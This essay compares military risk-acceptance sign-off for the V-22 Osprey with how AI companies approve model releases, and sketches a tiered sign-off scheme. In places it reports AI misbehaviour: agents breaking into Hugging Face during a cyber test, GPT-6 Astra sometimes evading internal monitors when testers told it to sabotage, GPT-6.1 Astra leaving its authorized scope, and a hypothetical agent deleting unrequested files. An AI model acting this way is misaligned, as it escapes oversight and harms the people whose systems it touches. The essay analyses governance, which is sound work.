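It is less clear whether fuller information would have saved this crew. Chip alerts are common and usually harmless. From 2019 to 2023, inclusions accounted for only 2% of gearbox removals prompted by chips, The Air Current reported from a January 2024 risk assessment. A pilot who knew that might still have treated the first few messages as a nuisance. But he had 49 minutes and several places to land, and a rule to land after the second message would have left him no discretion. The Air Force adopted such a rule after the crash. Crews must now land as soon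 as practical after one chip message and as soon as possible after two, and must stay within 30 minutes of a landing site.

A year later, another Air Force Osprey lost a gear to an inclusion while flying a few hundred feet above New Mexico. Within 13 seconds the crew decided to land, and they came down in a cattle pasture. Nobody was seriously hurt. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that investigators credited the squadron's greater awareness of the risk. They also found that the gear had shed no chips, the warning sign that the earlier probability estimates relied on.

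### Signing with the numbers in view

The clearest example of informed acceptance in the Osprey's record followed the New Mexico failure. NAVAIR paused flights, and on December 17, 2024 it completed a new assessment and shared it with the operators. The engineers counted 20 inclusion failures in about 800,000 flight hours. They calculated an observed rate of 3.75 catastrophic failures per million hours, counting the fatal crash and two near misses, and an upper bound of 7.45. The usual military limit for certifying an aircraft as airworthy is one catastrophic failure per 10 million hours.

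NAVAIR planned to replace the gears with ones made from steel melted a third time to remove impurities. The engineers expected this to cut inclusion failures by 85%, but concluded that the risk would remain Serious for the foreseeable future whatever the program did. Commanders from the Marine Corps, Air Force and Navy signed acknowledgments, and the fleet resumed flying on December 20, with extra restrictions on gearboxes with few hours because most of the cracks had appeared early in a gear's life.

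Cutting 7.45 failures per million hours by 85% leaves 1.1, just above the boundary with Medium risk. The Air Force's accident report put the benefit of the new steel at up to 90%. A 90% cut would leave about 0.75, which would lower the risk to Medium and allow the program manager to accept it.

The commanders still did what users must do under the standard. They saw a numerical risk estimate and the planned fixes, and they agreed to the risk in writing. Their reason was also defensible, because the Osprey flies faster and farther than a helicopter and can still land in confined spaces.

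The official who accepts the risk from the same steel can also differ by aircraft. The Marine Corps' H-1 helicopters use the steel in their main gearboxes, but by 2014 Bell had made almost ten times more of it, by weight, into Osprey parts than into H-1 parts. The 2022 assessment rated the H-1's risk Catastrophic and Improbable, so a program manager may accept that risk.

### A hazard that led to a flight limit

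Another hazard in the Osprey's drive system had an official rating for over a decade before anyone found an effective measure against it. The clutch between the engine and the gearbox can slip and then grab again, sending a surge of torque through the aircraft that can make the pilots lose control. NAVAIR calls this a hard clutch engagement. It first saw one in 2010 and rated the hazard I-D, or Serious.

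The program redesigned the clutch, ran tests and changed its procedures and simulators. But its engineers did not fully understand how the part that houses the clutch was failing, and the events continued. In June 2022, one such event caused a Marine Corps Osprey to crash, killing five people.

In February 2023, on the program office's recommendation, the services set a time limit on the part and restricted flights on aircraft with older ones until mechanics had replaced them. NAVAIR cited a progressive increase in hard clutch engagements and continuing engineering analysis. Dougherty and Walsh (2026), NAVAIR's commander and the program executive officer responsible for the Osprey, told Congress in their joint testimony, *V-22 Program Update*, that the fleet had since flown more than 127,000 hours without another incident.

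That is encouraging, particularly because the events had been getting more frequent. But when no events occur, a statistical rule of thumb estimates the highest rate still plausible at 95% confidence by dividing three by the number of trials. Here that is about 24 events per million hours, so the clean record alone isn't enough to tell how rare the events have become.

This is the best example in the Osprey's record of a known hazard changing how the services flew before NAVAIR had a new design ready. A rising count of events prompted the change, 13 years after the hazard was rated Serious and eight months after a fatal crash.

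### Nobody signs for the total

Under the standard, officials accept hazards one at a time, and the Osprey has at least twelve rated Serious. These twelve are in category I-D, which by definition means that each has an estimated rate of at least one catastrophe per million flight hours. Together they come to at least 12 per million, or about one catastrophe every two years at the rate the fleet flies. The actual record is three catastrophic outcomes in 840,000 hours, or about 3.6 per million. The estimates may be too high, or flight limits and repairs may have removed some of the risk. Both rates are far above the one per 10 million that the military usually requires of a new aircraft.

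NAVAIR's reviewers found that it enforces its airworthiness standards rigorously when it first certifies an aircraft but does not regularly check how much risk has accumulated since. The program also lacked standards for cumulative risk, according to Southern Maryland Chronicle's *NAVAIR affirms Osprey safety* (2025). An official asked to accept the twelfth Serious risk sees the same rating as on the first, even though the crew is already exposed to the other eleven.

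### Signatures without deadlines or money

The officials who accept a risk on the Osprey do not control the money to fix it. Moldafsky's reasons for the long delays include safety projects that lacked clear priorities or a sponsor willing to fund them, engineering work that lost out as budgets shifted, and no continuous review of mitigation plans and milestones. Dougherty and Walsh describe the program office as reducing safety problems "within the prioritized resources provided by the Services." A program executive officer can refuse a Serious risk and ask the services to stop flying, or accept it and ask them for funds, but neither decision obliges anyone to pay for a repair.

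As a result, vibration monitoring arrived slowly. In a 2014 assessment, Bell noted that better monitoring of gearbox vibration might catch a slow-growing crack early. On the Osprey that crashed in 2023, a system recorded vibrations five minutes before the first chip message, but the crew could not see them because the data could only be downloaded on the ground. The services were installing the first kits of a new monitoring system in December 2025, eleven years after Bell's suggestion, and *V-22 Osprey safety upgrade moves towards wider fleet installation*, from Shephard Media, reports a later $35.5 million order for 73 more.

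NAVAIR began delivering the improved gearboxes in January 2026. It aims to finish fitting gears made from the new steel by 2033 and the redesigned clutch housing by 2034. If the fleet flies 40,000 hours a year through 2033, the new gears arrive at a steady pace, and they prevent 85% of inclusion failures, the engineers' two rates imply roughly 0.7 to 1.4 more catastrophic gear failures before the work is complete. The stricter landing rules should prevent some of these. The commanders who signed in December 2024 accepted close to an even chance, or worse, of losing another aircraft to this hazard.

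Dougherty and Walsh told Congress that the program had eliminated 29 system safety risks and downgraded five more in the past 20 years. Those were presumably easier to fix, since the remaining risks need new parts across a fleet of hundreds of aircraft.

A deadline would have helped only if missing it had a consequence. The obvious consequence is grounding the aircraft, which the services have shown they can do. They grounded every Osprey for three months after the crash off Japan and paused flights again for about two weeks after the New Mexico failure. Both stops came after a gear had broken in flight, when commanders had physical evidence of the danger. Grounding the fleet in 2015 because a 2014 assessment had expired would have been much harder, and someone would have had to notice that it had.

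Some of this is changing. Since September 2023 NAVAIR has sought the users' agreement for Catastrophic risks rated Medium, so the program manager no longer decides those alone. Program executive officers must now review all of a program's risks each year, and crews get an annual briefing on open risks and what is being done about them. The Osprey's action plans list an owner, an estimated completion date and a source of funding, and a forum of senior commanders from the three services oversees the program. In February 2026 Dougherty and Walsh said that 24 of the NAVAIR review's 32 recommendations were closed. But GAO found that the new arrangements focused on the Navy and Marine Corps versions and left out non-system risks. In July 2026 it still listed all five of its own recommendations as open, including one asking the Pentagon to decide who is responsible for resolving known risks on time.

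## Who makes these decisions inside AI companies now?

Anyone can look up which services' commanders signed to accept the Osprey's gearbox risk in December 2024, but no comparable record exists for most AI releases. Anthropic and OpenAI publish a good deal about their models' capabilities and risks, and they say which office makes release decisions, but they rarely say who made a particular decision or what advice that person received.

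### Anthropic

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on July 8, 2026. Every three to six months, the company publishes a Risk Report covering all its publicly available models. The report also covers any internal models that pose significantly greater risks than earlier ones from automated research or misalignment, which means pursuing goals the developers did not intend. For each threat, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or sabotaging its developer's work, staff assess the residual risk, and the report must explain whether the benefits justify it.

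The approval process has four steps:

1. Internal experts assess the risks and draft the report.
2. Other staff look for gaps and weak methods. The company usually asks trusted outsiders too.
3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, approve the report. They also make the final decision on any plans to deploy or develop models that depend on it.
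4. They send their decision, the report and the internal feedback to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that chooses some of the company's directors.

Anthropic's board normally learns of a decision after two executives have made it. But the board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the report if an argument about what Anthropic calls marginal risk plays a major role in the decision. For example, Anthropic might argue that releasing a model that could help a poisoner adds little danger because a rival's model already offers the same help.

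This is the closest any of the three companies comes to a tiered sign-off, but the trigger is the type of argument rather than the size of the risk. If the two executives concluded that a model was very dangerous but that its benefits were greater still, they could approve it themselves. The Responsible Scaling Officer, who is one of the two, also makes the judgment calls on how the policy applies. The officer therefore presumably helps decide whether the comparison with rivals played a "major" role, in which case the two executives would lose the final say. The Pentagon's program managers have a similar conflict of interest, because their own staff rate the hazards.

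The first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI. Version 3.0, in February 2026, replaced that promise with narrower ones. Anthropic now commits to delay when it has a significant lead in building a highly capable model and cannot yet make a strong case for safety, or when all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures and it has yet to match them. It adds that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases. Anthropic argues that if careful companies stop alone, the least careful ones set the pace. That's a serious argument, but the change leaves Anthropic in much the same position as the Pentagon, where someone can accept a risk however badly it is rated.

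People outside the executive pair can apply pressure. At least 200 employees see the full report, staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously, and a third party checks about once a year whether the company followed its own procedures. Since April 2026, the Trust has been able to request an outside review and has had to approve the reviewers (Anthropic 2026, change log). Outside review is compulsory only when a report covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits information that matters for judging the risk. The reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and have 30 days to comment, so their criticism will often arrive after the decision. The company says it may later require the outside review to come before the board's review.

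Internal use of models is governed more loosely than the Pentagon's rule would allow, since that rule requires risk acceptance before exposure. Once Anthropic determines that a model already in use inside the company poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones, it has 30 days to publish its analysis. Its next Risk Report then has to discuss whether the decision to deploy the model internally still looks reasonable. The Responsible Scaling Officer's duties include approving relevant deployment decisions, so someone should have agreed beforehand, but outsiders can't see that until later.

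### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) rates models in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each area has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High could significantly increase the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before deploying it. A model that reaches Critical could create an unprecedented route to severe harm, and OpenAI must also have safeguards while developing it.

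At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company, reviews the evidence and recommends what to do. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the post that announced the framework's current version, the group sends its advice to OpenAI's leadership, which makes the final decision. An appendix to the framework defines leadership as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, and makes that person responsible for accepting any residual risk. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions, and the board may reverse them.

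OpenAI thus has a risk acceptance authority in almost the military sense, but the authority is the same at every level. The chief executive or a delegate accepts what remains of both High and Critical risks. The rule doesn't prevent the chief executive from delegating decisions on Critical risks while keeping those on High risks.

A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, dates from May 2026 and explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. It sorts capabilities into three tiers for cyber offense, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of control over a model. The top cyber tier repeats the Critical threshold almost word for word. OpenAI says it weighs the scale and probability of harm, adds a safety margin, and records why the remaining risk is acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate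 that reasoning. Recording those conditions is a good idea that MIL-STD-882E lacks. But OpenAI doesn't define an acceptable level of risk, and it refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of who decides about deployment.

OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting that framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The month before, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which does the assessing, but OpenAI replied that the team remains (Constantin, *OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026).

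OpenAI researchers now report incidents of misaligned behavior to senior safety and alignment leaders, who decide whether to investigate further, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that trains a model by rewarding successful behavior. The company was still writing the rules for this.

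According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), by November 18 a model needed to pass one safety review to move from research to internal use and another to reach the public. The company wrote that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board's committee. In the 2025 framework, the group's recommendation is a regular step. The new wording may only mean that routine reviews don't need the whole group, or it may mean that the group has become optional. The difference matters because the group is the only body in the process whose job is to tell the chief executive when the safeguards are inadequate.

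### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in 2025, gives the decision to committees. Staff test whether a model has reached a capability threshold, which the company calls a "critical capability level". If it has, they write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the safeguards reduce the risk enough. The model goes on general release only after the "appropriate corporate governance body" finds the case adequate. The February 2025 version gave three examples of bodies that might approve a response: the AGI Safety Council and the Responsibility and Safety Council, both within Google DeepMind, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. The September 2025 revision extended safety case reviews to some large-scale internal deployments.

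A committee may be harder for one executive to override, but it also spreads responsibility. The framework had no rule assigning types or levels of risk to particular councils, so a reader could not tell in advance who would approve a given model.

### The three structures compared

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is rated | Risk remaining from each threat, usually across several models at once | Whether a model is High or Critical in three areas, and whether its safeguards are sufficient | Whether a model has reached a critical capability level, and whether its safety case is adequate |
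| Who recommends | Internal experts, with feedback from other staff | Safety Advisory Group | Staff who write the safety case |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a delegate | A corporate council |
| Who can overrule | Board and Trust can withhold approval in marginal-risk cases | Board | No one specified |
| Must the board act? | Only if marginal risk plays a major role | No, though a board committee oversees | No |
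| What is published | Redacted Risk Reports, with each redaction disclosed | Evaluation results and safeguards, usually in a system card (a safety document issued with a model) | The framework, and safety findings for major models |

Any board can, of course, dismiss or instruct its chief executive. The table covers only the powers that the safety frameworks spell out.

None of the three companies sends a decision to a more senior person because the risk is worse. This is reasonable insofar as a frontier AI developer releases only a handful of major models a year, so its chief executive can review each one, while the Pentagon assigns decisions by rank so that senior officials don't have to review every hazard. But a chief executive is also responsible for revenue and launch dates and, unlike a program manager, usually keeps the decision no matter how bad the risk rating is.

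### OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra

On September 1, 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model, working with expert testers, found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and turned them into an attack that escaped the browser's protections and ran commands on the computer. The model also scored 100% on a public test of writing attacks for known flaws. OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of those flaws in training, so it built a newer set of 20, and Astra used two previously unknown flaws while solving it.

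In the same post the company concluded that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed requests in a test of attempts to get around its cyber restrictions, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Only a small group of testers would have access to its advanced cyber abilities at first. The public release began on September 3.

In this situation, the Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. After the Hugging Face breach, the company paused some training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks. It then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. On August 28, after putting new safety and security requirements in place, it restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra. It formally classified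 Astra as Critical four days later.

This may be how the rule should work, with the company stopping, writing tougher requirements and then resuming. Or development may have continued for part of August without an agreed Critical standard, because nobody had yet made the designation that would trigger the halt. The post gives no approval date for such a standard, so an outsider can't tell. One entry in a log like the military's hazard tracking system would settle the question.

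OpenAI was fairly open about the problems it had not solved. Its *Safety overview* (2026), published on release day, reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's and that the model can sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers instruct it to carry out sabotage. This weakens monitoring, one of the safeguards the company was relying on. A risk acceptance authority should have to see findings like these before signing.

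Under the framework, the final decision belonged to Sam Altman, the chief executive, or someone he designated. Both posts are written in the first person plural, and neither names a person who accepted the risk, gives the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation or mentions whether the board's committee reviewed the decision.

### OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra

Later that month OpenAI shelved a planned October release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests. Reuters reported this on September 28, 2026, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. In November OpenAI cited the model as an example of holding back a release when the company needs more time to meet its safety standards.

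OpenAI's decision to shelve a flagship model weeks before launch is the best public evidence that one of these structures can produce a refusal. The Osprey's record has few refusals that came before an accident. Shelving a model that late is expensive, particularly when rivals release new ones every month or two, and no law clearly required OpenAI to do it.

The refusal would be more informative if OpenAI had said how it came about. If the Safety Advisory Group recommended against release and Altman agreed, the advisory process worked as written. If Altman stopped the launch himself, it shows only that he was cautious on this occasion, a few months after an embarrassing breach. An advisory group shows its value when an executive follows its unwelcome advice, and it isn't clear whether that happened here. The military scheme has a similar gap. An official must sign to accept a risk, but the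 rules don't require an equally formal record when an official refuses one.

### Anthropic rates Claude Opus 5.5 "low"

Reuters reported the launch of Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, 2026. Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment in the model as "low".

Anthropic's "low" rating for the misalignment threat would be impossible under MIL-STD-882E. The company's policy describes that threat as sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. Such a mishap can only be classed as Catastrophic, and the military's matrix never rates Catastrophic mishaps Low. Anthropic's policy has no equivalent table and doesn't define "low", so the word reflects the company's overall judgment of a danger that is extremely severe but, in its view, very unlikely.

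It also isn't obvious who had to approve the rating. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer must both approve each Risk Report, but those come out only every three to six months. Between reports, Anthropic publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analyzed, and the policy doesn't apply the four-step process to that analysis. The only approval the policy clearly requires for a single release is the Responsible Scaling Officer's. Most likely, then, the officer approved the deployment, possibly with the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the board didn't vote. The policy doesn't require Anthropic to publish a record of the approval, so the names, any dissent and the internal feedback may stay private.

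It matters who makes these decisions because they depend so much on judgment. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but wrote that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Two competent people could read the same test results and give different ratings.

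### What laws and agreements require

Governments based much of their AI regulation on the companies' own practices. GovAI counts 11 other companies that have followed Anthropic in adopting a safety framework. Such frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act, so it is not very surprising that these laws require companies to have a decision process but mostly leave its design to them.

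The European Union is the most specific. Developers can follow its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Code's safety and security chapter asks a signatory to define risk tiers in measurable terms, to set out how it will determine whether a risk is acceptable, to allow a safety margin, and not to go ahead if the risk is unacceptable. It also divides responsibility among several people:

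- A board committee or an independent body oversees how the company manages the risks.
- Executives who run the business activities that create the risks own them.
- At least one other executive, who does not run those activities, supports and monitors the work.
- An internal auditor or similar party checks that the process is sound.

The third role would ease the conflict of interest that the Pentagon's program managers have. But the Code doesn't require a more senior person to accept a higher tier of risk. For EU purposes, OpenAI has given the oversight role to the board of its subsidiary OpenAI Ireland Limited. It is unclear how much influence that board has over a release decision made in San Francisco.

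SB 53, the California law that took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier AI developers to publish a framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company, and how its internal governance ensures that staff follow the process. Any arrangement could satisfy this, including one where the chief executive decides everything. But because the law holds companies to what they publish, a company that put a tiered sign-off in its framework would presumably have to use it.

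OpenAI designates its *Frontier Governance Framework* as its framework for SB 53, but its rules on who accepts residual risk are in the *Preparedness Framework*, which the first document cites for "additional detail". Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and handles SB 53 in a separate compliance framework. A court might or might not treat a breach of the sign-off rules in the voluntary documents as a breach of SB 53.

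The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is weaker as law but more direct about company structure. President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed it on September 29, 2026. The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. A board committee that had to approve the worst risks would be a real step toward the military model, but one that only receives reports would change little at OpenAI, which already has such a committee.

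In November OpenAI started on the outside checks by naming four organizations to assess its work from within, and it linked the arrangement to the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo Research will study whether models could covertly work against their developers, and METR will run two assessments of alignment and monitoring on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in the company's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyze models during training. The assessors get access to unreleased models, training data and researchers, which should make the evidence behind a decision more reliable. They examine and report, but nothing in ITPro's account suggests that they can block a release.

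California sued OpenAI the same week. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control, and that the company puts growth ahead of safety. OpenAI has not yet answered those claims in court. The case could reveal internal records of who approved what, as the crash investigation did for the Osprey's gearbox.

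## What would a tiered sign-off scheme look like in an AI company?

OpenAI published a version of a tiered sign-off scheme in 2022, the year before the first edition of its Preparedness Framework. Its researchers applied the military's grid of severity and probability to Codex, a language model trained to write code, and assigned a decision to every cell.

### OpenAI's hazard analysis for Codex

In *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models*, Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues (2022) describe how OpenAI assessed the risks of offering Codex through an API, an interface that lets customers' software send requests to a model. They kept the five MIL-STD-882E probability levels from Frequent to Improbable and left out Eliminated. They rewrote the severity categories because they thought the standard definitions did not cover the new harms that language models can cause.

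| Severity category | Harm in the Codex version |
|---|---|
| Catastrophic (1) | Death, permanent total disability, "direct harm", loss of the system, or irreversible significant environmental damage |
| Critical (2) | Permanent partial disability; injuries, manipulation, radicalization or discrimination that may put several people in hospital; consequential errors affecting many people; reversible significant environmental damage |
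| Major (3) | Injury or consequential errors affecting a few people, or reversible moderate environmental damage |
| Minor (4) | Injury or error with no long-term harm, or minimal environmental damage |

A consequential error is a mistake in judgment that makes someone's life worse, such as a wrong medical decision based on false information. The military's categories cover such errors only if someone is injured or loses money. But adding "direct harm" to the top category was careless. Khlaaf and colleagues define direct harm to include abusive text that makes a reader suffer, so someone applying the definitions literally would rate a cruel message as Catastrophic, the same as a death.

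The decision table has four bands. Risks in the worst band are unacceptable, and the company must "stop operations and rectify immediately". In the second band, upper management decides whether to accept or reject the risk. Risks in the third band are acceptable with management review, and those in the fourth need no review. The grid below shows the decision for each cell, with brackets around the three cells where the military matrix gives a milder rating.

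| | Frequent (A) | Probable (B) | Occasional (C) | Remote (D) | Improbable (E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic (1) | Stop | Stop | Stop | Upper management | Review |
| Critical (2) | Stop | Stop | Upper management | Upper management (military: Medium) | Review |
| Major (3) | Stop (military: Serious) | Upper management | Upper management (military: Medium) | Review | Review |
| Minor (4) | Review | Review | No review | No review | No review |

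The other 17 cells match exactly if "stop" corresponds to High, "upper management" to Serious, "review" to Medium and "no review" to Low. The important difference is that a component acquisition executive may accept a High risk, while nobody at OpenAI could accept a risk in the "stop" band.

The idea of an unacceptable band came from the military. An appendix to the 1993 revision, *MIL-STD-882C*, includes an example that groups the 20 cells exactly as the Codex table does and labels the worst six "unacceptable". Revision E follows the appendix's second example, in which a senior official may accept even a High risk. But that example was stricter about deadly hazards than revision E is. Under it, the Navy's head of acquisition would have decided on the Osprey's twelve I-D hazards and a program executive officer on the sixteen I-E hazards, in each case one rank higher than under revision E.

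OpenAI did change who decides on the two middle bands. In the 1993 example, it is the "managing activity", the government organization buying the system, while in the Codex table it is the management of the company that built the system. The military scheme never lets a contractor accept the risk of its own product, so the Codex version dropped a separation that the original depended on.

Khlaaf and colleagues printed three sample hazards with ratings before and after controls.

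| Hazard | Before | Controls | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex helps an outsider build weapons or aerospace systems | 1E, review | Limits on the number of requests and on generating helper functions | 3E, review |
| Codex writes code that encodes bias against some groups | 2B, stop | Usage policies, blocked outputs, documentation, curated training data | 2C, upper management |
| Codex adds further bugs to code that already has some | 2B, stop | Code-scanning tools, targeted training, documentation | 2C, upper management |

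The controls lower the bias and bug hazards by one probability level each, just enough to turn a risk nobody may accept into one that executives may accept. In the military's example bands, one level is roughly a tenfold reduction in probability. The researchers wrote that how much each control lowers a rating was still an open question, so the one-level reduction was a judgment, and the most important one. They proposed ways to check it, including repeated evaluations and red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

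The weapons row is also odd, because the controls lower its severity from Catastrophic to Major, although limiting requests would more plausibly reduce the probability of a deadly outcome than its severity. The change doesn't affect the decision, because 1E and 3E are both in the review band. The original rating also depended on what Codex could not yet do.

The published analysis does not define "upper management" or record anyone's decision on these hazards. OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework has nothing like the four bands.

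### Rating a model where people will use it

After leaving OpenAI, Khlaaf returned to the subject in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), which recommended MIL-STD-882E as a base for AI risk assessment. The security firm Trail of Bits published the paper in March 2023, before today's safety frameworks. It reached the preprint site arXiv only in 2026, so it can look like a response to them.

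Khlaaf argues for system safety partly by pointing out the weaknesses of the alternatives. Engineers often use failure modes and effects analysis to study how each component could break and how often. That suits hardware, whose parts fail at random and at measurable rates, but counting random breakdowns will not find the design flaws that make software fail. Threat modeling, borrowed from cybersecurity, deals with attacks on a system rather than the harm the system does to people around it. System safety covers the whole system, including harm that occurs when everything works as intended. For that reason, Khlaaf also objects to equating safety with alignment, which means getting a model to act on human intentions and values.

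She criticized the Codex method, which she had helped to write, for not making clear how to apply it across many different uses. She proposes defining an operational design domain, a term from automated driving for the conditions in which a system is meant to work properly. Evidence that a car is safe on a highway in clear weather does not show that it is safe on city streets in a storm. Similarly, aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design, not vehicles in general. For each hazard, assessors would record the field of use, the people involved, the part of the system where the harm arises, any protected groups affected and the assets at stake.

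One of her sample entries is a skin-cancer classifier that could miss cancers in people with darker skin because its training data did not properly represent them. She rates the hazard 2B, which would mean "stop" under the Codex table. Her version has no decision table, though. Assessors keep adding mitigations and recalculating the ratings until they have eliminated all undesirable risk. She also treats how to estimate likelihood as outside the paper's scope. Her paper therefore gives a better account of what to rate, but a company would still need a rule for who signs off on the risk.

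One difficulty is that a general-purpose model has thousands of possible uses. Khlaaf argues that assessors should not have to start by evaluating every conceivable task, and that each intended use needs its own assessment. This is reasonable for accidents, and it fits the military practice of accepting risk for one configuration and one way of operating. It works less well for misuse, because malicious users will ignore the intended domain. A company would therefore have to define the domain partly by who gets access. OpenAI did something similar when it limited GPT-6 Astra's advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. A tiered scheme could require one risk acceptance for that group and a separate one, harder to obtain, for the public.

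### Ceilings, owners and auditors

The military scheme sets no limit on acceptable risk. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025, mostly at SaferAI) proposes that each developer start by setting a risk tolerance, a level of total risk that it commits not to exceed. The paper's example is a chance of no more than 10% a year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

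A developer then turns the tolerance into pairs of measurable thresholds, one for danger, such as the model's score on a hacking test, and one for protection, such as how hard the model is to steal. In a fictional example, a model that scores 60% on a set of hacking tasks needs a specified level of security to keep the chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1% a year. If the developer cannot reach the required protection, it must pause development.

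They also describe the tolerance as a budget that the developer can divide among capabilities. With such a budget, someone on the Osprey program would have had a total risk to sign off on.

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* assigns each risk an owner, a senior manager responsible for it. Senior managers make the decisions under written go/no-go rules. A chief risk officer advises and challenges them but owns no risks, the board oversees them, and independent auditors check the process. A register lists each risk's owner, its level before and after mitigation, and an action plan with timelines and resources. The timelines and resources matter because the Osprey's old assessments often lacked deadlines and funding. The framework places most of the risk management work before the final training run, when there is less pressure from release dates.

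Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, had already adapted a similar division of labor from banking and other industries:

- The people who build and sell the products manage the risks those products create. Responsibility rises from research leads to an executive such as the chief technology officer.
- Risk and legal staff support the builders and challenge their decisions. A chief risk officer is accountable for this process.
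- Internal auditors check the work of both groups and report directly to the board.

The auditors' direct reporting line to the board matters because outside directors work part-time and otherwise learn about risks mostly from the executives they are supposed to oversee. The European Union's later Code of Practice assigns responsibilities in much the same way.

*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) combines MIL-STD-882E with civilian standards for machinery and medical software, and fits the result to the Pentagon's process for buying equipment. It warns that much of the older safety literature was not designed for risks that cause no direct physical harm, the same gap that led OpenAI to rewrite the severity categories. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that AI safety work has failed to set risk thresholds, leaving room for the logic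 of an arms race to set them instead. It cites MIL-STD-882E as a standard that does define thresholds for acceptable risk, but this gives the standard too much credit, because its matrix sets no upper limit on the risk that can be accepted.

*AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) goes further and proposes a formal decision on whether a specific system may operate in a specific setting. It argues that current governance tools describe risks and set out plans to reduce them, whereas aviation regulators issue airworthiness certificates.

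### An illustrative scheme

The table below shows a hypothetical scheme. It uses the MIL-STD-882E matrix, adds a limit like the one in the Codex table, and gives the chief risk officer the advisory role that Campos and colleagues describe.

| Risk level | Who may accept it | What that person needs first |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Lead of the product or model team | An entry in the risk register |
| Medium | Executive in charge of product or research | A rating from the central risk staff |
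| Serious | Chief executive | Written advice from the chief risk officer |
| High | Committee of independent directors | That advice and the chief executive's written case |
| Above the ceiling | Nobody | Not applicable |

The ceiling covers only Catastrophic mishaps rated Frequent or Probable. The whole "stop" band from the Codex table includes every High cell, so using it would leave the directors nothing to decide. In the Pentagon, the same person accepts Medium and Low risks, but here they go to different people because the team lead is under the most direct deadline pressure. The risk staff set the ratings for the same reason.

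Suppose the company sells an AI agent that works inside customers' computer systems and can delete files. The hazard is that it may delete things nobody asked it to. In pilot tests, the agent wipes a customer's live records at a rate of 2 in 1,000 customers per year. The engineers then require the customer to confirm each deletion, which cuts the rate to 1 in 2,000. For a billing company, a wipe costs $2 million to repair, so the mishap is Critical. For a hospital, one wipe in ten leads to a patient's death, so the mishap is Catastrophic. These figures are invented.

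| Customer | Yearly chance of the mishap before the fix | After the fix | Who accepts the risk after the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing company | 2 in 1,000 (Occasional), Serious | 5 in 10,000 (Remote), Medium | Executive in charge of product |
| Hospital | 2 in 10,000 (Remote), Serious | 5 in 100,000 (Remote), Serious | Chief executive |

The practical benefit of Khlaaf's domains is that different people can decide on each use, even though the flaw and the fix are identical. The company could start selling to billing companies while the chief executive considers whether 1,000 hospitals should use an agent that would be expected to cause one death every 20 years even after the fix. Under the Codex table, the billing risk would still need upper management's sign-off after the fix, because that table treats Critical and Remote more strictly.

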